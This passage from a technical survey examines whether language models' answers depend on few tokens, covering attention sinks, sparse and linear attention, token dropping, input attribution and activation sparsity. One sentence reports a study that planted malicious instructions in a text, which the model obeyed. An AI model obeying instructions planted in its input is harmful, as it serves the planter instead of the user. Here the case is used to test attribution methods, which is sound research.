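Case studies support the idea. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and another in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and dormant on encyclopedia text. BERT's verb–object head behaves the same way.

Fu and colleagues also report evidence that complicates this picture. When they averaged the factor over all tokens, the same heads were strongly active while many others were nearly off, in models with ordinary softmax, a sink logit or explicit gates. The imbalance grew during training. The nearly inactive heads could be off for every input, in which case they aren't switches, or they could act only on rare triggers like apostrophes. An average can't distinguish these cases, but removing Llama's sink heads damaged its text prediction, which suggests that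 at least some of them act on rare triggers.

Even when a sink works as a switch, it controls only whether a head is active, not how many tokens the head attends to when it is. In Ran-Milo's task, a trained softmax head on a 16-token sequence with the trigger in eighth place puts nearly all its weight on the first token in every row except the trigger's. At the trigger it has to average seven tokens, so the only row that produces an output is also the least concentrated.

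## What the success of sparse attention shows

Marion and colleagues also argue that models that attend to only some of the tokens can match models that attend to all of them. This argument avoids the problems with attention maps because it relies on a model's accuracy instead of its attention weights. But it is not strong, because a model can attend to few tokens in each layer and still give an answer that depends on many. A token that one layer skips can affect the answer through another.

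### Patterns fixed in advance

The Sparse Transformer, which Child and colleagues introduced in 2019, selects tokens by position, not relevance. Full attention over $n$ tokens needs about $n^2$ scores per head, or 100 million for 10,000 tokens. The Sparse Transformer replaces the full rows with two short patterns that alternate from layer to layer. In the *strided* version, a token attends to its $w$ nearest predecessors under one pattern and every $w$-th earlier token under the other. The *fixed* version divides the sequence into blocks of $w$ tokens. A token attends to its own block under one pattern and the last token of each earlier block under the other.

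A row then has at most about $w$ entries under one pattern and $n/w$ under the other. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at $w = \sqrt n$, so a layer computes on the order of $n\sqrt n$ scores. For 10,000 tokens, this is about 100 entries per row and one million scores per layer, a hundredth of the original number.

The Sparse Transformer set records at the time for predicting images pixel by pixel and Wikipedia text character by character. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* that fixed patterns like its own have the drawback of ignoring the input. With $w = 100$, the strided pattern lets token 10,000 attend to token 9,900 but never to token 9,850, whatever the tokens contain. Softmax still weights the tokens inside the pattern by their content, but the choice of which tokens to skip doesn't depend on content. The Sparse Transformer's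 success therefore can't show that the skipped tokens were irrelevant.

### How sparse layers compute dense functions

With the fixed pattern, two layers are enough for an output to depend on every token. Suppose nine tokens, each holding a number, are split into three blocks of three. In the first layer, the last token of each block averages its block and stores the result in a spare entry of its vector. In the second layer, the ninth token averages the three stored results.

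| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4, 1, 1 | 2, 5, 2 | 3, 0, 9 |
| Last token of the block after layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ninth token after layer 2 | | | 3 |

The result, 3, is the average of all nine numbers, so raising any one of them by 9 raises it by 1. This holds even though each row involved has only three nonzero weights, all equal to 1/3. With 10,000 tokens in blocks of 100, each row would read 1% of the tokens and the output would still be the average of the whole sequence. In general, two layers that each read $k$ tokens per query can combine up to $k^2$ tokens. Several current systems read 2,048 tokens per query, so two layers could combine up to about 4.2 million.

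Yun and colleagues prove a much more general version. For any fixed sequence length, sparse Transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences as closely as desired, on average over a bounded set of inputs. Two heads per layer are enough, each with vectors of length 1. The patterns must meet three conditions:

- Every token reads itself.
- Some chain of direct connections passes through all the tokens.
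- After a finite number of layers, every token has read every other, directly or through intermediaries.

The last condition is unavoidable, since an output can't depend on a token whose information never arrives.

Some patterns meet these conditions with a number of connections proportional to $n$. In the star pattern, each ordinary token attends to itself, its two neighbours and one relay token, and the relay attends to every token. That takes about $5n$ connections, or 50,000 for 10,000 tokens. The relay's row of the attention matrix is dense, but combining a window of neighbours with a few relay tokens is a common design.

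The theorem is about what networks can represent, and the network it constructs is far too deep to build. For ten tokens, each a single number on a grid with steps of 0.1, one stage of the construction needs about $10^{11}$ layers. The corresponding proof for full attention needs just as many, so the depth doesn't count against sparse attention in particular. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that training finds such solutions.

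Yun and colleagues also trained small networks to copy a random sequence of 127 symbols. This task is as sparse as possible, because each output depends on exactly one earlier token, always the same distance back. One layer with the strided pattern got 0.8% right, no better than guessing among the 128 possible symbols, presumably because the pattern didn't include the token to copy. Two layers got between 81% and 100%, depending on how the heads shared the pattern. The star pattern got only 30% with two layers, though it was among the best in their tests of next-word prediction on short texts. So a sparse architecture can succeed on tasks where every token matters and still fail on one where each output depends on a single token.

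### Models trained to read few tokens

Newer systems choose tokens by content, so their success is better evidence about relevance. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, adds a small selector to each layer. As Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, the selector scores every earlier token for each query, using shorter vectors than the main attention does. The model then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, it skips 98.4% of the tokens.

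DeepSeek starts from a model already trained with full attention. At first, only the selector trains, learning to predict the combined weight that the model's heads give each token. The model then switches to sparse attention and trains along with the selector. The selector therefore learns to imitate the attention map, with no training signal for which tokens matter for the answer. If the map has a sink, the selector learns to pick it.

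Zan and colleagues, who build the LongCat models at the Chinese company Meituan, fix half of this budget by position. Each query reads the first 16 tokens, the 1,024 most recent ones and about 1,000 that the selector chooses. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, instead select 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query in each of four groups of heads. They tested this in a model with 109 billion parameters. The table compares these systems with full attention on two collections of long-text tests. HELMET covers tasks including recall, question answering, citation and summarisation, and RULER consists mostly of synthetic tests of finding, tracking and counting items.

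| System | Test | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's method in a LongCat model | HELMET | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| LongCat's method in the same model | HELMET | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| MiniMax, converted from full attention | HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax, converted from full attention | RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | 72.1 |

The losses are small or absent. Lai and colleagues also trained a sparse model almost from the start, and its prediction error nearly matched that of the full-attention model over three trillion tokens of training. Their converted model lost 2.1 points on the HELMET tasks for ranking or using retrieved passages, and gained 2.4 on learning from examples in the prompt.

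Selection by content matters. When Lai and colleagues replaced the selector with the first block and a window of recent tokens, at the same budget, the model predicted text from agent tasks less well. Zan and colleagues found that the first 16 tokens and the recent window held about 83% of the attention weight in a full-attention model. But a model that could read only the first few and the most recent tokens had a clearly higher error, so the remaining 17% included something the model needed.

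These results support the claim that, within a single layer, a query can usually manage with about 2,000 well-chosen vectors. They are weaker support for the sparse-token assumption, partly because 2,000 is far more than one or a few. MiniMax's four head groups can also choose different blocks, so one query may read up to 8,192 tokens per layer. Different layers need partly different tokens too. In LongCat's full-attention model, neighbouring layers shared only 57% of their top 2,048 tokens. When Zan and colleagues made four layers share one selection, accuracy at finding a planted line in 128,000 tokens was 82%, compared with 96% when two layers shared it. Doubling the budget to 4,096 tokens didn't recover the loss in their other long-text test.

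The selector also has to score every earlier token, so the choice of tokens depends on all of them even though the attention step is sparse. Zan and colleagues measured that, at a length of about one million tokens, the selector takes 90% of the computing time of a layer that uses DeepSeek's method.

### Converting a model in a few hundred steps

If full-attention models are already sparse, converting them to sparse attention should take little training. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) tests this on Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. The method places the same passage at both ends of a long text and ranks attention heads by how much weight they give the earlier copy when processing the later one. The top 15% become "retrieval heads", which can read tokens anywhere in the text. The other heads read only the first four tokens and the 8,192 most recent ones. While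 the model writes, a retrieval head scores earlier tokens using vectors of length 16 and reads as many as it needs to cover an estimated 90% of its attention weight. After about 600 steps of training to imitate the original model's predictions, the sparse model scored 85.5 on RULER texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original.

The number of tokens had to vary by query. With a fixed 4,096 tokens per query, the score fell to 70.5. One query about a planted fact had 96.6% of its weight on two tokens, while a query at the word "Galápagos" needed about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of its weight. On texts averaging about 35,000 tokens, the variable budget came to about 8,500 tokens, or 24% of the text. Other models needed a similar share, a fifth to a quarter of blocks, for the same coverage.

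DeepSeek's method works with a fixed budget of 2,048 tokens, though a fixed 4,096 was too few for Zhou and colleagues. The two differ in models, tests and selectors, but the amount of training is a plausible reason. Zan and colleagues trained their selector on 7.5 billion tokens before turning on sparse attention, then continued training the whole model. Over that much training, the rest of the network can adapt to a fixed budget. If this is the explanation, the success of trained sparse attention is partly due to the training, not just to how many tokens the tasks required.

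Zhou and colleagues conclude that full-attention models are "already intrinsically sparse". However, their retrieval heads use full attention while the model processes the prompt, and start selecting tokens only when the model writes its answer. By then, the vector of each prompt token may already contain information from much of the earlier text, as in the two-layer example, so 2,000 of these vectors may contain information from more than 2,000 words.

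### Summarising the unread tail

Methods that drop tokens without any retraining show what the skipped tokens contribute, because the model has had no chance to adapt. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAttention*, compare discarding the unread tokens, estimating their contribution from a random sample, and replacing them all with one summary token. Suppose a head reads the tokens in a set $S$ exactly and leaves $N$ tokens unread, with average score $\bar s$ and average value $\bar v$. The output with a summary token is

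$$\hat o = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j} v_j + N e^{\bar s}\, \bar v}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j} + N e^{\bar s}}.$$

In the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, one token leads all the others by 5 points but has only 1.5% of the weight. If its value is 1 and the other values average zero, the full output is 0.015. Discarding the other tokens and rescaling gives 1, which is nearly 70 times too large, while the summary token matches the full output exactly.

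The summary is exact here because the unread tokens have equal scores. If their scores were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the summary would understate their total weight by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.6 for $\sigma = 1$ and 7.4 for $\sigma = 2$. Yu and colleagues therefore group tokens that are likely to get similar scores into 64 clusters, each with its own summary. They also read more tokens exactly in the clusters where they expect the summary to be least accurate.

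In the two heads examined, even a single summary token gave a lower output error than discarding or sampling with a practical, imperfect method for selecting tokens. With perfect selection, the summary token had the lowest error only at small budgets. The next table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder RULER tasks with 32,000-token texts.

| Method | Tokens read | Score |
|---|---|---|
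| Full attention | 100% | 87.0 |
| Selected tokens and a random sample | 5% | 67.4 |
| Selected tokens and summaries, same selector | 5% | 77.9 |
| Full method with a better selector | 5% | 86.8 |
| Full method with a better selector | 1% | 86.3 |

Switching from a sample to summaries raised the score by more than ten points, and the better selector contributed most of the remaining gain. The skipped tokens collectively affected the answer, but averages of them were mostly enough.

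This doesn't prove that the skipped tokens carried relevant information. In the example, the tail contributes nothing of its own, but leaving it out makes the leader's contribution far too large. A network trained with full attention may depend on the tail to dilute the leader, even if the tail tokens are uninformative. The experiment shows that the network uses the tail, but doesn't show that the task requires it.

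Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, found much greater tolerance for dropping tokens without replacing them. They tested 20 models, selecting the highest-weighted tokens exactly while the model wrote its answer. Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of full attention when it read one token in 50, but Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on the harder RULER tasks. Adding a random sample of the remaining tokens restored nearly all of the small models' scores, although Yu and colleagues found that sampling did worse than discarding at such budgets. The two studies used different models, and Yu and colleagues used an imperfect selector in their accuracy tests. Because model size changed the result on the same tasks at the same length, tolerance for dropping tokens can't be a measure of the tasks alone.

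### The same argument for low rank

Sparse attention isn't the only cheap alternative that works. Linear attention replaces the exponential $e^{s_{ij}}$ with a dot product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$ between vectors of $r$ numbers. The sum over tokens then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_j \big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j^\top = \phi(q_i)^\top \Big(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the same for every query, so the model can update it with each new token without returning to earlier ones. Before masking, the matrix of weights has rank at most $r$, so every row is a linear combination of the same $r$ rows.

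Low rank and sparsity are nearly opposite properties. If every token attends only to itself, the attention map has one nonzero weight per row and the highest possible rank, whereas a map in which every token attends equally to all tokens has rank 1 and no small set of tokens covers it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and MiniMax's M1 are capable language models that combine linear-attention layers with softmax layers. If the success of sparse attention justified assuming that few tokens matter, the success of these hybrids would equally justify assuming that attention has low rank.

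MiniMax's choices illustrate that a model's architecture is poor evidence about the structure of language. M1, from June 2025, was a hybrid with linear attention. M2, released that October, returned to full attention in every layer, after the company found weaknesses in multi-step reasoning that standard benchmarks had not revealed. In 2026, M3 adopted the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues describe. The structure of language stayed the same over that year, but computing costs, software and the available tests changed, and those factors largely determine which architecture a company picks.

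The hybrids keep some softmax layers because a memory of fixed size can't look up an arbitrary token in a long text, whereas DeepSeek's and MiniMax's sparse models can use sparse attention in all their layers. Sparsity therefore comes closer to being enough by itself, but many of the systems combine the two. Zhou and colleagues choose tokens using scores of rank at most 16, and Yu and colleagues add 64 cluster summaries to the tokens they read exactly. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B nearly matched full attention on the harder RULER tasks with 64 sink tokens and only four others. Its linear-attention layers presumably still took in every token, which may be why its softmax layers needed so few.

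### Few tokens per layer and few relevant tokens

Joshi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sparsity. A head's output has only $d$ numbers, so when there are many more than $d$ tokens, different attention weights can produce the same output. They conclude that dense attention loses information in long texts and that sparse attention is the better goal.

The premise is right, but it supports neither side. The average of a million tokens also fits into $d$ numbers, and if the task requires only the average, a head that computes it loses nothing relevant. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with $d$ entries is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. For values of length 128, any head's output can be reproduced exactly from at most 129 tokens with new weights, even if the output is the plain average of a million tokens. So the existence of a sparse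 substitute is no evidence about the task. Finding the substitute may require computing the full output first, and the chosen tokens needn't be more relevant than the rest.

Practical systems do something harder than the theorem requires, since they pick tokens by their scores before computing the output. Their success shows that, on the tests used, high-scoring tokens and the help of other layers are enough. The best evidence this gives for the sparse-token assumption is that the number of tokens read doesn't grow with the text. MiniMax's model reads 2,048 tokens per query and head group at both 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and performs close to full attention at the longer length. That would be hard on a task where every token mattered separately to every query. The evidence is less clear for models that haven't been retrained. Joshi and colleagues found that models tolerated about the same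 *share* of dropped tokens at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though they had expected longer texts to allow a larger share.

Even a constant attention budget limits only how many tokens one query can attend to in one layer. Testing the sparse-token assumption requires changing or deleting tokens in the input, where no layer can recover them, and checking whether the correct answer changes.

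## How many tokens an answer depends on

Some tasks are defined in a way that determines whether an answer depends on few tokens or many. In a retrieval task, the answer appears in one or a few places in the text, as when a model must find the date of a meeting in a long email thread. An aggregation task, such as counting the emails that mention a price, needs information from many places. The sparse-token assumption holds for retrieval and fails for aggregation, so its value to a theory of language models depends on how much of their work is retrieval.

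### Softmax wins at retrieval

Shen, Li and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, 2024) trained a softmax Transformer and three alternatives that need less computation. They trained each at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. TNL and cosFormer2 use linear attention. HGRN2 is a linear recurrent network, which Duranthon and colleagues group with state-space models, which also keep only a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. The "needle" test hides a question and its answer in up to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, and longer texts count for more in the score. The table gives the results at 7 billion parameters.

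| Model | Needle test | Commonsense questions | Perplexity on encyclopedia text (lower is better) | Long-document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.7 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| TNL | 20.5 | 58.6 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| cosFormer2 | 23.6 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| HGRN2 | 30.8 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

The softmax model scores about twice as high as the best alternative on the needle test and slightly lower on commonsense questions. The gap on the needle test first appears at 410 million parameters, where the softmax model scores 52 and the others score at most 14. Below that size, every model fails the test.

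Duranthon and colleagues replot these results to motivate single-location regression as a model of retrieval. The long-document tasks, which consist of summarisation, question answering and inference, fit less neatly. Softmax has no clear lead on these tasks, which Shen and colleagues count as retrieval and generation and Duranthon and colleagues count as general language ability.

The commonsense questions are short, so a fixed-size summary can hold everything in them, whether one word matters or all of them do. The near-tie on these questions is therefore not evidence that their answers depend on many tokens. The comparison only identifies a kind of task where going back to individual tokens helps, and sparse-token models describe that kind of task.

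Attention may do more than retrieve, though. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention heads in three models that mix attention layers with recurrent ones. Without attention, all three scored zero on the needle test, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. In Jamba, the largest of the three, removing attention lowered the score by about 7 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tests, but by about 42 points on the MMLU exam. Keeping around 15% of the heads limited the MMLU loss to about 6 points.

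Michalak and Abreu conclude that harder language tasks need retrieval too. They may be right, since their version of the exam puts five worked examples and a list of answer options in the prompt. But the result would also be expected if attention did several jobs. Moreover, removing a part that a network has learned to rely on is harsher than training a network without it, as Shen and colleagues did.

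### Where sparse attention fails first

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares six training-free sparse attention methods on nine tasks. These methods skip tokens in a model trained with full attention. The paper tests Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, at sparsity levels up to 95%, where sparsity is the share of query–key pairs skipped. It classifies tasks by scope (how much information the answer needs) and dispersion (how hard that information is to locate).

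| Tasks | What the answer needs | Where performance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Three question-answering sets, each question about one numbered document | A passage in that document | Little loss even at 95% sparsity |
| Finding the values of 4 keys; answering 16 questions about chapters of a story | 4 or 16 separate facts | Substantial loss at 80–90% |
| Naming the 10 most frequent words in a list; finding the 3 chapters of a story without a purchase | The whole text (high scope) | Loss from 50–67% with some methods |
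| Following chains of variable assignments; naming the item acquired just before a given one | A few linked facts (high dispersion) | Loss from 50–67% with some methods |

The first and third rows fit the idea that sparse attention suits tasks with few relevant tokens, but the other two complicate it. Sixteen facts take up at most a few hundred tokens, and at 90% sparsity a method still reads about 1,600 of 16,000 tokens per query. That is enough to include everything the answers need, so the loss must come from picking the wrong tokens or from disturbing the model in some other way.

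The chain tasks also have few relevant tokens. In the story version, the answer depends on two neighbouring chapters, but nothing in the earlier chapter marks it as relevant until the model has found the later one. Single-location regression excludes this situation because a fixed direction marks the relevant token. Performance on chain tasks falls as early as on tasks that involve the whole text, so for these methods the ease of finding the relevant tokens matters as much as their number.

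Even the common-word task can be solved from part of the text. Each of the ten target words appears 30 times, and every other word appears three times. In a random half of the list, a target word appears about 15 times and any other word at most three, so someone who saw only that half would almost always name the right ten. If a model fails this task at 50% sparsity, the cause isn't a lack of information in the tokens it is allowed to read.

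The best method also depends on the task. Three of the methods work while the model reads the prompt. Vertical-Slash, which mostly picks one set of tokens for all queries, does well when the answer is in one place. Block-Sparse, which picks different blocks of text for different groups of queries, does better when the model has to combine several parts. FlexPrefill, which lets each head use as many tokens as it needs to cover a set share of its attention weight, does no better than Vertical-Slash. Nawrot and colleagues suspect that attention sinks use up that share.

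The other three methods work while the model writes its answer. Quest, which chooses pages of 16 tokens again for each query, tolerates the most sparsity overall. The two methods that permanently delete tokens do worse, since a deleted token may matter later.

Averaged over all tasks and methods, longer texts tolerated more sparsity. When the models read one token in 20, they lost about 33% of their full-attention performance at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To keep the loss near 20%, they needed about 1,600 tokens (a tenth of the text) at 16,000, 2,200 (a fifteenth) at 32,000 and 3,300 (a twentieth) at 64,000. The number needed doubled when the length quadrupled, so it grew roughly like the square root of the length.

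Nawrot and colleagues suggest that new information becomes rarer as a text goes on. Another possible reason is that full attention itself does worse on hard tasks in long texts. Tasks that a model already fails add little to its average score, so the average mainly reflects the easier tasks that tolerate sparsity.

### When dropping tokens improves the answer

Yang and Li explain theoretically why the same truncation can help one task and hurt another. In their model, one planted token has a high score $\mu$ and a distinctive value. The other scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the other values scatter around an average. Exact attention gives the planted token a weight $w_e$. Truncated attention keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, rescales their weights to sum to 1, and gives the planted token a larger weight $w_s$.

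The correct output is a mixture, with a share $\alpha$ of the planted token's value and a share $1-\alpha$ of the average of the others. For $\alpha = 1$ the task is pure retrieval, and for $\alpha = 0$ it is a plain average. If $D$ is the distance between the planted value and the average, then apart from random noise in the values the errors are

$$\text{exact: } |\alpha - w_e|\,D, \qquad \text{truncated: } |\alpha - w_s|\,D.$$

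Truncation is therefore better when $\alpha$ is above $(w_e + w_s)/2$, and exact attention is better below it.

Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, $\sigma = 1$, the planted token scores 7 and $k = 10$. Before normalisation, the planted token's weight is $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$ and the other tokens' weights sum to about 16,500, so $w_e$ is about 0.06. The weights of the nine highest-scoring others sum to only about 270, so $w_s$ is about 0.80. With $D = 1$, the errors are as follows.

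| Correct output | Exact attention | Ten tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| The planted token's value ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The average of the others ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| A mixture with $\alpha = 0.43$ | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The theorem requires the planted score to exceed the highest of the other scores, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$, by more than $\log k$, so that the planted token can outweigh the other kept tokens together. The score must also stay clearly below $\log L$, since otherwise exact attention would find the token without help. In the example, the range is roughly 6.6 to 9.2. The theorem also requires that no small group of the other kept tokens holds most of the remaining weight. Yang and Li note that this needs checking for any real head.

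Yang and Li's simulations reproduced the switch, at $\alpha = 0.50$ in their setting. They then estimated $\alpha$ for real retrieval and aggregation tasks to test whether it predicted which method was more accurate. The estimates differed between tasks, but the difference in accuracy between the methods did not change sign as predicted. In a frozen pretrained model, exact and truncated attention were statistically indistinguishable. Yang and Li conclude that a single number is not enough to describe a real task.

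Two differences may explain the failure. The theorem is about a single row of attention, whereas a language model combines many heads over many layers, and later layers can correct one head's errors. In the theorem, the correct output is also a point between two vectors, while the output of a head in the middle of a network has no known correct value.

An experiment by Michalak and Abreu supports the retrieval half of the theorem. They let a small hybrid model, RecurrentGemma-2B, read the prompt normally, then set the attention weights on all tokens except the needle's to zero while it wrote its answer. Accuracy rose from 50% to 86%. Setting only the needle's weights to zero lowered it to 4%. So for this model the other tokens were a distraction, as in the theorem. However, the experimenters knew where the needle was, and a practical method would have to find it.

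### Deleting sentences and watching the output

Deleting text from the input, unlike skipping tokens in attention, hides it from every layer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which sentences of a text caused a language model to write a given statement. They delete a random half or so of the sentences, compute the probability $f$ that the model would still write the same statement, and repeat this with other random selections. Then they fit a linear model,

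$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ stayed in and 0 if not, so that $w_j$ measures how much the statement depends on sentence $j$. They fit the weights with the lasso, which favours solutions where most weights are exactly zero.

The lasso's success is evidence of sparsity. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for it to estimate the weights of a text's 98 sentences. So few measurements can't determine 98 unrelated weights, but they can be enough to recover a few large weights when the rest are near zero. With few measurements, the lasso predicted the effect of new deletions better than ordinary regression did on news summaries and on questions about encyclopedia articles.

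Cohen-Wang and colleagues also deleted sentences one at a time. They called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The number of relevant sentences was usually small, even in long texts. The news articles averaged 32 sentences and the encyclopedia articles 103.

This count can be too low in three ways. If a text states a fact twice, deleting either sentence changes little, so neither counts as relevant. A threshold also hides many small effects, as it does with attention weights. A hundred sentences that each changed the probability by 5% would all count as irrelevant, although together they could change it about 130-fold. The accuracy of the sparse fit suggests that this is uncommon. Finally, the count covers only one sentence of the model's response, so a three-sentence summary may depend on three times as many sentences as any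 one of its statements.

In the same experiments, adding up each sentence's attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers, identified the important sentences almost as well as ContextCite in Llama-3-8B, but poorly in Phi-3-mini. Attention maps therefore reflect a model's dependence on its input better in some models than in others.

Later methods mostly reduce the compute needed for the measurement. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time deletion, for example by using a smaller model in place of the original, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) keeps the linear model of deletion effects.

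### Words that matter together

A linear model gives each part of the text its own effect and so misses combinations. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each sound negative but together express praise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, include such combinations. They mask random sets of words or sentences, record the model's output, and write it as a sum over all possible sets $T$ of the $n$ parts:

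$$f(m) = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} (-1)^{|T \cap m|}\, F(T),$$

where $m$ is the set of masked parts and the coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the parts in $T$ matter jointly. There are $2^n$ coefficients, far too many to estimate, so the method works only if almost all are close to zero. Kang and colleagues borrowed techniques from error-correcting codes to find the large ones in texts of up to about 1,000 words.

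The approach worked on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long texts, it predicted the model's output up to 20% better than methods that treat each part separately. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs less computation and beat the lasso by roughly 15% to 25% on four datasets. About 200 coefficients were enough for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

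A model's output can depend on every word even when few of its coefficients are nonzero. If a model scored a 300-word review by adding up a separate contribution from each word, every word would matter, but only 301 of the $2^{300}$ coefficients would be nonzero, or about $10^{-86}$ percent. Kang and colleagues report that about $10^{-100}$ percent of the coefficients in their fits were nonzero. That rules out complicated dependence on the whole text, but the output could still depend on all of it in a simple way. Two hundred coefficients for a review of a few hundred words could involve most of the words or only a few dozen.

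Butler and colleagues also found that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one of its words did too. These models are therefore unlikely to depend on words as in the parity task, where only the full combination carries information. The finding is still consistent with rules that need two words at once. If an output is 1 only when two particular words are both present, each word's own coefficient is as large as the pair's.

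### The model's dependence and the task's

All these experiments measure what a model's output depends on, which may differ from what the correct output depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement, and they measure causes. When they planted malicious instructions in a text and the model obeyed, their method ranked the planted passage as the most influential in more than 95% of cases, even though the correct answer to the user's question did not depend on it.

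Kang and colleagues give a similar example with a variant of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from five people on the track, and the model has to judge whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. The researchers traced the error largely to a combination of four words that also appear in the familiar version of the puzzle: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The correct answer depends instead on the word "away".

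Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions again using only the highest-scoring parts of the text, and compared its answers with the true ones. Accuracy improved on two datasets. On Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with encyclopedia articles, accuracy was higher with the best 8 sentences than with the whole article. For these questions, a small part of the text is enough for a correct answer, although the method needed the full text to find that part.

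HotpotQA, the other dataset, comes with human labels for the sentences each answer requires. On questions that need at most three sentences, Kang and colleagues' method recovered the labelled sentences better than competing methods. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way combination was exactly the three that people had labelled, so the model depended on the same few sentences that the task requires. But three sentences contain dozens of tokens, and the answer requires combining the sentences, so even this task fits a model with several relevant tokens better than single-location regression. HotpotQA also surrounds the supporting passages with distractors, so its labels show how sparse a retrieval task can be, but not how often people ask language models to do retrieval.

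## Sparse activations in feed-forward layers and the theory built on them

Theorists have also turned an observation about feed-forward layers into an assumption. Researchers found that trained networks leave most hidden units at zero for any one token, and learning theorists then studied networks that do so by definition. Because this assumption is about the network itself, anyone with access to the network can check it by counting the nonzero units.

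### The lazy neuron phenomenon

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers and 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward layer, and counted the nonzero activations. The model uses ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Before training, about 50% of the units were active, because random weights make about half the inputs positive. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 units per token in each layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. In a vision Transformer trained with ReLU, 6.3% of units were active after training.

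Different tokens activate different units. In the first layer of a pretrained T5, about 93.5% of the units were active on fewer than one token in ten, a few were active on around half the tokens, and every unit was active on at least one of the 409,600 tokens tested. Wider layers had more active units, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer. Similarly, covering a head's attention in a longer text takes more tokens but a smaller share of the text.

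The share of exact zeros depends heavily on the activation function. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU and with SiLU (also called Swish), the function inside SwiGLU. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU.

| Model | Activation function | Exact zeros after training |
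|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 97.3% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | ReLU | 94.8% |
| Same model | SiLU, then ReLU for the last 5% of training | 79.9% |
| Same model | SiLU | 0.0002% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Squared ReLU | 92.7% |
| GPT with 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU | 82% |

In the small GPT, the share of zero activations began at about 50%, as in T5, and rose quickly. In Nemotron-H the share hardly varied, and every batch of test text averaged at least 91.8%.

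Some of the zeros in the 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model come from dead units, which no input activates. Lomeli and colleagues found that many hidden units had incoming weights close to zero. A ReLU unit receives no gradient when its input is negative, so a unit that is negative for every input stops learning. If half the units were dead, for example, a total of 94.8% zeros would mean that the others were active on about 10% of tokens. The ReLU model also did slightly worse than the SiLU model, with an average benchmark score of 0.441 against 0.454. Choosing at random between the two functions for negative inputs during most of training, and then switching to ReLU, gave 0.451 with 88.5% zeros. This suggests that much of the gap came from the difficulty of training with ReLU rather than from sparsity itself.

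### Critical sparsity in gated layers

For SwiGLU models, which have almost no exact zeros, Szatkowski and colleagues ask how many activations a researcher can set to zero without doing harm. Their top-p rule keeps the largest activations in a vector, regardless of sign, until they make up a share $p$ of the vector's total absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. It is the counterpart of coverage for attention weights. Take the vector

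$$(4,\ -3,\ 1.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ -0.1),$$

whose absolute values sum to 10. For $p = 0.8$, the rule needs a total of at least 8. The two largest entries give 7 and the third brings the total to 8.5, so it keeps three entries and sets five to zero.

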